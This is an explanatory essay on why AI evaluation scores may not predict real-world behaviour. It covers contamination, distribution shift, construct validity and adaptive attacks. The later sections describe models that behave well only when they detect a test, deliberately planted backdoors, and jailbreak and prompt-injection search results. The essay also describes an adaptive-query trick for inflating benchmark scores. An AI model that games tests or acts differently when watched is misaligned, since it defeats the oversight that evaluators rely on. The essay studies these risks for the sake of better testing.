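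The simple formula predicted that scores would be 2.77 times as variable with ten templates as with 100. On templates Qiu had set aside for checking, the figure was 3.52. It exceeded the prediction because the 100-template test used a large part of a limited supply of templates, which made its scores steadier than the formula assumes. A fuller formula that allowed for this predicted 3.49. Qiu also found that the extra variability can't be detected from the results of a test with very few groups. When he took all 40 programming tasks from a single project, there were no other groups to compare, so he had to estimate $\rho$ from earlier results.

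### Choosing a system by its test score

Developers usually test several versions of a system. They try a prompt, look at the score, change something and keep the version that scored best. The test items then influence which system they end up with, so the second condition fails.

Suppose the retailer tries 100 prompts, each of which would be exactly 98% accurate over the archive, with mistakes falling at random. The scores will scatter around 980 out of 1,000, and the best will typically be about 990. The retailer picks that prompt, expects 500 wrong decisions a month and gets 1,000. In practice, different prompts fail on many of the same requests, so the gap between expected and actual errors would be smaller.

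If the candidates are all fixed before testing begins, the damage is limited. For $k$ candidates, Hoeffding's margin becomes

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}},$$

which is 6.4 points for 100 candidates and only 9.4 points for a million. The danger is much greater when each new candidate depends on earlier scores, because every score gives away a little about the answers.

In an extreme case, a developer can get a high test score without knowing anything about refunds. She submits 1,000 random lists of "pay" and "refuse" decisions for the 1,000 test requests, and learns only the total score of each list. About half the lists score a little under 500, and she reverses every decision in those. Then, for each request, she chooses the decision that most of the lists now give. Her choices will be right on about 79% of the test requests, but her method will do no better than chance on new ones.

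This was a serious worry for image recognition, where thousands of researchers spent years competing on the same few tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new tests for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 model scored 98.4% on the old test, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.1% to 98.6%. It scored 95.5% on the new one, so its error rate almost tripled.

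To find the cause, they split the difference in error rate into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a model's error rates on the old and new tests, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ its average error rates over the populations that the two tests sample. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{reuse}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{different source}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

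Chance was too small to explain the drop, since the margin for 10,000 new ImageNet pictures was at most about one point. Reuse of the old test doesn't explain it either. It should have hurt the newest models most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning, but they had the smallest drops. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with 1.7. The remaining explanation is a difference in source. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old ImageNet test.

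Reusing the test data did far less harm on these benchmarks than it could have. But a confidence interval is still an unreliable forecast of performance on new inputs, because even a team that tried hard to draw from the same source, and documented every step, ended up drawing from a different one.

### Why rankings survived

The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new tests. Moritz Hardt emphasizes this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where he argues that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went beyond rebuilding ImageNet and assembled a dataset of the same size that was otherwise as different as possible. When they retrained the main ImageNet designs on it, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

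The order stays the same partly because new images that are harder for one model are usually harder for every model, so all the scores fall. Chance in which items get into the test has a similar effect. An unusually difficult item tends to lower both scores in a comparison, so it mostly cancels out of the difference between them. If two models' item scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, testing both models on the same items halves the variance of the difference, compared with testing each on its own set.

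Hardt's account also depends on how the models learned. Researchers in the ImageNet era trained their models on the same images, so a difference in score reflected a difference in the models. Language models learn from huge collections of web text that outsiders can't inspect, and one model may have seen far more material like the test than another. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it. He also warns that rankings are less stable on benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. He thinks benchmarks worked so well for so long "mostly by sheer luck".

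A stable ranking would help the retailer choose between two assistants, but it wouldn't help with staffing, because the number of wrong decisions depends on the score. *ImageNot* compared designs retrained on the new data. It is evidence that a good design stays good when retrained, but it doesn't show that a finished assistant will keep outperforming another on requests it wasn't built for.

### Test items in the training data

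Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the data a model learned from. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the items and has accuracy $a$ on the rest, it scores $c + (1-c)a$. An assistant that had memorised 80% of the retailer's test and was right on 90% of everything else would score 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. It would still be wrong on 10% of new inputs, so the retailer would get 5,000 wrong decisions a month instead of the 1,000 it expected from the score.

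In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new grade-school mathematics problems, called GSM1k, to match the popular benchmark GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored clearly lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

Programming benchmarks are more likely to overlap with training data, because their tasks come from public software projects that AI developers also use for training. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. Each task gives the model a real bug report, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

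Many of the hidden tests are faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in about 82 (59.4%). Some tests require a function name that isn't in the bug report, and others check for fixes to different bugs. If no one could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%.

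The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix, or word-for-word details of the task, on at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. The two problems also make each other worse, because a model that has seen the official solution can pass a test that unfairly rejects other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the hidden test required but the task description didn't mention.

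It is easier to find signs that a model has seen a test item than to measure how many points it gained as a result. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test that shows a model about the first 60% of a problem and checks whether it can supply the rest, or even the answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) hid parts of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and counted 72.5% of the sampled questions as memorised, on average across six models. That figure is probably too high, because DeepSeek-R1 had the most partial matches but never recovered a hidden word exactly, and a capable model can guess what a plausible wrong answer looks like. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), earlier researchers found that models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside the benchmark.

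A test that finds no sign of contamination is also inconclusive. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions with the official ones and found little overlap in wording. It acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model could well remember which function contained the bug and write its own fix.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the effect in points. They disguised the software projects in SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting parts of the code and the bug report, without changing what the program does. A model that solves the task by reasoning should do about as well as before.

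| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming alone lowered the scores of the first three models by 6 to 7.4 points each, whereas rewording the bug report did not lower the scores of two of them. The agents also spent much longer navigating the code. On one task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

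To check whether the disguise simply makes the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% both with and without it. This supports their reading, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the model solved only 19 of the 110. A loss in the same proportion as on the old benchmark would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The experiment also can't separate memory of the answers from general familiarity with well-known software. That familiarity helps people who work on such software, but not a company whose code is private.

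### Fresh, recent and secret items

The obvious remedy is to write new test items, which a computer can generate in unlimited numbers. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new tests of safety, privacy and related behaviour, and ranked 24 models on them. On safety, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking from fixed tests. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two was −0.016, where 1 means identical orders, −1 means opposite orders and about 0 means unrelated orders.

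Deniz and colleagues found that the fixed ranking averaged nine tests of two different things. Seven measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two measured whether its output contains harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, $\tau$ rose to 0.67, so memorisation of the fixed tests is not the only possible explanation for the disagreement. Deniz and colleagues stress that disagreement between old and new items does not by itself show whether the models or the tests are responsible.

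Generated items also come from their own source. *SSP-Bench* selects difficult prompts that separate strong models from weak ones. This is useful for ranking models, but the score does not estimate average performance on ordinary requests. If a generator only changes the names and numbers in a few templates, a thousand new items may provide very little new evidence, as Qiu's results show.

Another approach is to use items that appeared after the model's training ended. The model can't have seen them, though it may have seen similar ones. The supply is limited, and the items stop being new as soon as somebody trains the next model. The mix of recent items may also differ from that of older ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% on recent programming tasks and 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination alone can't explain a gap that large if disguising the projects lowered the model's score by only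 11 points. The retailer has a larger supply of new items than most, because it receives thousands of requests every week. It could test the assistant on last week's requests, as long as its staff decide the right answers without looking at the assistant's.

The retailer could also keep its test items secret by setting aside 1,000 requests at random, letting nobody look at them until the assistant is finished, and then using them only once. That would restore both conditions for the interval of 96.9% to 98.8%. OpenAI recommends privately written tests for the same reason, although it notes they are expensive.

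In July, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) for developers who want an outside test. Organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests without releasing the data. The first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE had results for one model at launch, according to the road map from NIST (2026), but NIST hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually.

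Secrecy keeps test items out of the training data. If the rules allow it, though, a developer can still submit ten versions of a model and publicise the best. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key; the flaws in SWE-bench Verified came to light because engineers could read the tasks. And a secret dataset might not resemble anyone's actual work. NIST's *FAQs* tell readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and say that some generalisation might become possible once AITE has many more datasets.

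## New inputs that differ from the test data

The refund assistant's accuracy interval of 96.9% to 98.8% applies to requests like those in the archive. Next month's customers may write about things the archive doesn't cover, such as a new range of doorbells or a courier strike. Suppose that 20% of real requests are of a kind absent from the test, and that the assistant gets 98% of the others right. Its overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 78.4% (0.8 × 0.98), if it got every unfamiliar request wrong, to 98.4%, if it got them all right. With 50,000 requests a month, that means between 800 and 10,800 wrong decisions.

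More generally, if a share $w$ of real inputs is of a kind absent from the test, and accuracy on the rest is $a$, then accuracy in use, $A_P$, lies in the range

$$(1-w)\,a \;\le\; A_P \;\le\; (1-w)\,a + w.$$

The width of this range is $w$, however large the test. The example treats 98% as exact, and allowing for sampling error widens the range slightly, to between 77.5% and 99.0%. Testing another million archived requests would remove the sampling error but leave the 20-point range. Testing just 100 of the unfamiliar requests would narrow the range far more. If the assistant got 90 of them right, the retailer could expect an overall accuracy of about 95% to 97%.

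### Why the test alone sets no limit

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes this argument to its extreme. A test on items drawn from $Q$ bounds the system's failure rate on $Q$. But the system could fail on every input in some region $A$ that $Q$ almost never samples and that makes up nearly all of $P$. If $Q(A)$ is one in a million, a test of 1,000 items has a 99.9% chance of containing nothing from $A$. If $P(A)$ is 0.99, the system fails on at least 99% of the inputs it meets in use. A retailer that tests on an almost entirely English archive and then opens in Brazil could be in roughly this position.

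To get any limit at all, the retailer needs a linking assumption. One that would be enough is that no input is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the test source. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) \;\le\; c\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x) = c\,\mathbb{E}_Q[h].$$

With $c = 3$, a failure rate of 2% on the archive means a failure rate of at most 6% in use. If the system receives inputs in use that never occur in $Q$, no finite $c$ exists, and the failure rate on the archive no longer gives an upper limit on the failure rate in use.

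### Assumptions that connect the test to use

The simplest linking assumption is that $P$ equals $Q$. This holds if the retailer draws its test items at random from live requests and the requests don't change before it acts on the result. Matching the two distributions is easy to get wrong even with care. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, their new images turned out to be harder than the originals. The assistant can also change $P$. If customers discover that mentioning an allergy gets them a refund, more of them will mention one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) lists this kind of feedback among the things an assessor should examine.

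A weaker assumption is that the same kinds of input turn up in different proportions. The retailer can then correct the score by reweighting it. If $a_k$ is the assistant's accuracy on kind $k$ and $p_k$ is that kind's share of real requests, the forecast is

$$A_P = \sum_k p_k\,a_k.$$

Suppose the 1,000 test requests break down as follows, and that many presents arrive broken after Christmas.

| Kind of request | Test items | Right | Accuracy | Share of test | Share in January |
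|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 600 | 597 | 99.5% | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong size | 300 | 294 | 98% | 30% | 20% |
| Broken goods | 100 | 89 | 89% | 10% | 50% |

The forecast for January is 0.3 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.89, or about 94%, so the retailer should expect about 3,000 wrong decisions, not 1,000. The forecast is also less precise than the original score, because half of it depends on only 100 items. Given the uncertainty about broken goods alone, it could be from about 90% to 96%.

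Reweighting works only if every kind of input appears in the test and accuracy within each kind stays the same. The second condition is hard to check because people define the kinds, and inputs with the same label can differ in ways that affect accuracy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the results wouldn't predict performance on similar problems with larger numbers. Both sets of problems would have the label "competition mathematics" in a reweighting table.

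Another common assumption is that systems that score higher on old data will also score higher on new data, even though all the scores may be lower. The main historical evidence is the rebuilt ImageNet test of 2019, on which models trained on the same images ranked in nearly the same order as on the original test. The assumption can fail when there are several ways to score well on the old data and only some of them work on the new data.

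### Models with the same score that behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently on data from other sources.

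Suppose the retailer allows returns within 30 days of delivery. One version of the assistant counts from the delivery date and another counts from the order date. If every parcel in the archive arrived the next day, the two versions would agree on nearly every test request, so the test score could not be used to choose between them. If a courier strike then stretched deliveries to three weeks, the version that counts from the order date would start refusing customers who had received their goods only ten days earlier.

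Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, demonstrated this with 278 small language models. The models had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed, which set their starting values and the order of the data. The data were lines of text about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The data did not include the cities' coordinates, so the models had to infer the map from these statements. By the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, all 278 models had errors on the training task within a band of 5%.

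Yang and Park then trained each model on a new task. Given four cities, it had to work out, to within 10 degrees, the angle between the line joining one pair and the line joining the other. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. On new examples of this kind, the median model was 89% accurate. On examples that mixed cities from the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%.

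The ordinary test score had a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy on the mixed examples, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation. But many models that failed on the mixed examples did as well on the familiar ones as the models that succeeded. Pretraining error predicted accuracy on the mixed examples no better. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining error, only two were among the 15 most accurate on the mixed examples, about what a random choice would give.

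A further experiment suggests why outputs on familiar inputs reveal so little. Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good model's outputs on the original text. The poor models then predicted the same next token as the good one slightly more often, but their accuracy on mixed examples stayed at about 7%. Training them to imitate the good model's internal representation of the cities raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. The models performed differently because they represented the cities differently, but two models with different representations could still produce much the same text.

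These are tiny models in an artificial world, and mixing the regions is a severe change. Copying internal representations in the same way also improved generalisation in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small models trained on ordinary text, but the results don't show how much large commercial models vary from seed to seed. They do show that the kind of test item matters more than the number, because a few hundred mixed examples would have separated the good models from the poor ones, which could have tied on any number of ordinary examples.

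### Evidence of a gap between tests and use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and in the real world. The report, which drew on more than 100 experts, gives three reasons for the gap. Many benchmarks don't accurately measure the capability they are meant to, benchmark performance doesn't reliably predict behaviour in use, and nobody can anticipate every way a system might fail. The report describes two studies to support the second reason.

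For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They took the training data from 1,617 real conversations and rewrote the model's replies in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. Afterwards, the models scored about the same as before on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AdvBench (refusing harmful requests), except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

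The results were very different when Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and the increase was largest on medicine, at 8.6 points. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Training on the same conversations in a colder style increased errors much less and sometimes reduced them, so warmth itself seems to be the cause.

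Bengio and colleagues report an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points. That range comes from the summary of Ibrahim and colleagues' study, and it remains in the version published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The average of 7.4 points is a better guide to the typical effect. Bengio and colleagues also infer that some harms surface only during deployment, which goes further than the evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors before any deployment, by testing models on fixed datasets and adding a sentence or two to the questions. Their study is strong evidence that a score on one benchmark can't substitute for a score on another. It also means that a retailer needs to retest its assistant after giving it a friendlier tone.

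In their other example, which is medical, Bengio and colleagues report that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Bhimani (2025) explains in *A New Realm of AI Safety & Validation* that the developer, Hippocratic AI, collected these by having 6,234 US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, evaluate 307,038 calls with its AI. Bhimani is the company's chief medical officer and presents this as a way of validating the product. The exercise looks more like a very large test by professionals than a record of ordinary use, and patients may behave differently on the phone.

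So there is good reason to think there is a gap, but these two studies don't measure its size. Measuring it would require comparing a system's test score with an audited sample of the same system's decisions in use. The retailer could do this cheaply by having its staff check a few hundred random live decisions.

### Whether the items measure the ability named

A test can mislead even if its items match the inputs in use. The retailer's answer key records what its staff decided. If they wrongly refused many claims for broken goods, an assistant that copies them will score well, because the test measures agreement with staff rather than whether refund decisions are correct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, which measures traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

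Bean and colleagues reviewed how well language model benchmarks deal with this. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them down by keyword, an automatic screen and manual checks to 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a set of questions about each one. Some of the results were:

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
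|---|---|
| Define what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Choose items at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Take all items from whatever data were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |

When papers defined what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were open to dispute, such as those of "harmlessness". Benchmarks can also measure something unintended. About a fifth required answers in a structured format, so a model could lose points for formatting even when its answer was correct.

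The percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review covers published academic benchmarks, so it doesn't show how good companies' private tests are. Still, since so few benchmarks use randomly chosen items, the earlier error margins often describe a hypothetical population.

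In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on benchmarks, Reuel discusses the 87% score on GPQA that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 under the label "graduate-level reasoning". GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A reader might take the score to mean that the model reasons like a graduate student, can write a research paper, or can help with school homework. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Reuel doubts that GPQA supports even the label, because it covers only three subjects and a model can pick the right option without much reasoning. A high score is better evidence for the narrower claim that the model can answer difficult multiple-choice science questions.

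### When the tested system is not the one in use

Even if the inputs match and the test items are valid, the customer may be using a different system from the one the evaluator tested. Evaluators usually test a model through its API, the interface that programmers use. Most people use a chat window, where the company may add instructions, moderation and web search.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out ChatGPT users. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. They asked each question three times in each of four set-ups, which gave 4,812 responses.

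| Accuracy | API, no search | Chat, no search | API with search | Chat with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Web search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by up to 8 points. On SafetyBench, the API scored higher than the chat window without search but lower with it. An evaluator who tested only the API without search would have reported 88.5% for a product that scored 84.4% in the form many people use.

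Some of this variation is the ordinary randomness of repeated runs. To separate that randomness from differences between the API and chat, Encarnación and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question. On SafetyBench without search, two API answers disagreed 4.3% of the time and two chat answers 8.2%, but an API answer and a chat answer disagreed 10.3% of the time. The pattern was the same in the other conditions, so whether people use the API or chat has a modest effect of its own. Sources varied much more. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a typical question appeared in both the API and the chat answers.

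The audit covers one model over one week, and the gap between API and chat on BBQ was small enough to be due to chance. Even without knowing whether the results hold for every model, the retailer can avoid the problem by running its test through the chat window its customers will use, with the same instructions and tools.

### How far safety tests are from ordinary queries

Kaur tried to measure the difference between $Q$ and $P$ directly for tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Kaur compared prompts from two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur used two similarity scores. One compares the prompts' words, giving more weight to rare ones, and the other uses a neural network to compare their meaning.

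The average similarity of benchmark prompts to each other was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, but their similarity to real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. The benchmarks therefore cover a narrow set of prompts, and a model's results on them are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary conversations.

The benchmarks may still serve their purpose, because they imitate people who are trying to get harmful help, and such people write unusual prompts. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question. The figures would also be easier to interpret if we knew how similar ordinary queries are to each other, because queries on thousands of subjects may not closely resemble anything. Even when similarity is low, a model may behave just as well as it did on the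 test, and it may fail on a close paraphrase of a test prompt. The measurement gives a reason to doubt that $P$ equals $Q$, but it can't replace testing on inputs from $P$.

### Declaring the assumptions

Every score relies on a linking assumption, so one remedy is to make developers write theirs down. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose this in *Declare and Justify* for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to design biological weapons. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful ones. If the model fails, they infer that it is safe to release.

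Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identify three main assumptions behind that inference for an existing model. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. Any model that can do the harmful tasks must also be able to do the substitute tasks, because otherwise it could fail the test and still do harm by another route. And the evaluators must have brought out the model's full abilities. Predicting the capabilities of future models requires further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop.

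They think developers could perhaps justify the assumptions about existing models when the danger is misuse by people, since experts can study what such people would try. They see no clear way to justify them when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might use methods that no human has considered. Under their proposal, developers would publish each assumption and its justification where this is safe, and outside experts would review them. Regulators could halt development if the tests revealed too much danger or the justifications were inadequate.

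Strictly enforcing this rule could stop work on some high-risk systems even if no test had found a danger, because, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, many of the assumptions can't be justified well at present. Whether that is a flaw depends mostly on how much harm an undetected danger could do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* takes a more graduated approach, in which the evidence required depends on how severe and reversible the errors are and what the alternatives would be. In this approach, the provider of a system supplies evidence of its abilities and known limitations, and the organisation that uses it has to justify applying that evidence to its own setting, which takes more than completing a checklist.

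For the retailer, a declaration could be that at most 5% of next month's requests will be of kinds absent from the archive, and that the assistant will remain 98% accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy would then be between 93.1% and 98.1%. Staff can check the 5% by sorting a sample of last week's requests, and the 98% by auditing live decisions. If 12% of requests turn out to be of new kinds, the lower end of the range falls to 86.2%, and the retailer knows which kinds to test next.

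## Attackers, and models that can tell they are being tested

Most of the calculations so far assume that testing changes neither the inputs nor the system's behaviour on them. This assumption can fail if a fraudster studies the assistant's replies and writes messages that make it go wrong, or if a model detects signs of a test and behaves differently because of them. The usual error margins cover neither case, because they only allow for chance variation from random sampling.

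### One failing input is enough

Suppose that one request in a million contains wording that makes the assistant refund any sum the customer names. A random test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly include no such request, and the retailer would have to test about 690,000 for an even chance of finding one. At 50,000 requests a month, an ordinary customer would use the wording by chance about once every 20 months. The effect on average accuracy would be negligible, but a fraudster who found the wording once could use it every day.

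If $h(x)$ is the chance that the assistant fails on input $x$, the average failure rate and the worst case are

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[h(x)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_x h(x).$$

A random test estimates the average but puts almost no limit on the worst case, because an input with $h(x) = 1$ can be too rare to affect the average. The fraudster also changes $P$ by sending a one-in-a-million message repeatedly, so a linking assumption based on past requests no longer holds.

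An attacker may need far fewer than a million attempts to find the message. A six-digit combination lock has a million settings, and someone who tries them in random order needs about half a million attempts on average. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, they need at most ten attempts per digit, or 60 in all. A system's replies can help an attacker in the same way, though less reliably.

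### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers have studied this mainly with jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the model reads for someone else, such as a web page. Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks, many of them written for older models.

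In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences with attacks adjusted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adjusted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers allowed the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing power that would take. They also tested each defence on its own, whereas a company can combine several.

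Two studies found smaller effects. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that almost completely stopped a fixed attack failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

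In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared random search with directed search for jailbreaks that combine known techniques. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. A combination counted as a success if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Successes among 1,000 random combinations | Successes among 500 expert combinations |
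|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Even random search cost only about $58 per success for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues note that the zeros don't guarantee security. They left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies, which a determined attacker could use.

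Some developers now run both fixed and adaptive tests. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had designed to get past GPT models. Astra refused more of them than older models did, which OpenAI says was to be expected because the prompts targeted earlier models. A fixed set of attacks can therefore make a new model look more robust than it is, because nobody has yet searched for its particular weaknesses.

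In OpenAI's adaptive test, the attacker gets $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it resists them all. If each attempt had the same independent chance $q$ of succeeding, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in one of OpenAI's prompt-injection tests. If real attempts were independent and succeeded at the same rate, an attacker would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 attempts. But similar attempts tend to fail together, while an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance than 88%.

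Adaptive tests are hard to reproduce because the attacks depend on the system and on the attacker's skill. The industry consortium MLCommons published a more repeatable measurement in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 prompts to eight models, first unchanged and then with known jailbreak techniques applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% across eleven techniques. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

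Maple and colleagues claim to have built a complete procedure, from choosing the models to grading the responses, that auditors can check and later versions can improve on. They do not claim that it measures resistance to new attacks. The benchmark tests only known attack techniques, delivered in a single message, and its average includes techniques that a competent attacker would drop after a few tries. Three of the larger models scored as safer under attack than without it. This could be real robustness, but the models may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or the automatic graders may have made mistakes.

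### A model that behaves well only when tested

A test can also mislead without any attacker. Imagine a model that checks every input for signs of a test. Let $T$ be the set of inputs that resemble a test, $G$ a well-behaved model and $B$ a badly behaved one. The imagined model is

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} G(x) & \text{if } x \in T,\\ B(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If every test item is in $T$, then $M$ and $G$ respond in the same way throughout the test, and any score is as likely from one as from the other. By Bayes' rule, the score leaves the odds between them unchanged:

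$$\frac{\Pr(M \mid \text{score})}{\Pr(G \mid \text{score})} = \frac{\Pr(M)}{\Pr(G)}.$$

If a retailer knows it has either $M$ or $G$ and puts the chance of $M$ at 1%, it should still put it at 1% after a million perfect test answers. Adding the missing kinds of input solved the earlier problem of inputs missing from a test, but it doesn't solve this one if the new items also look like tests.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and kept pollution low during it, while the cars emitted far more on the road. A model could recognise a test from a very simple sign. For example, every request in the retailer's archive might have last year's date, while live requests have today's.

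### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest developer can deliberately build a similar weakness into a model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

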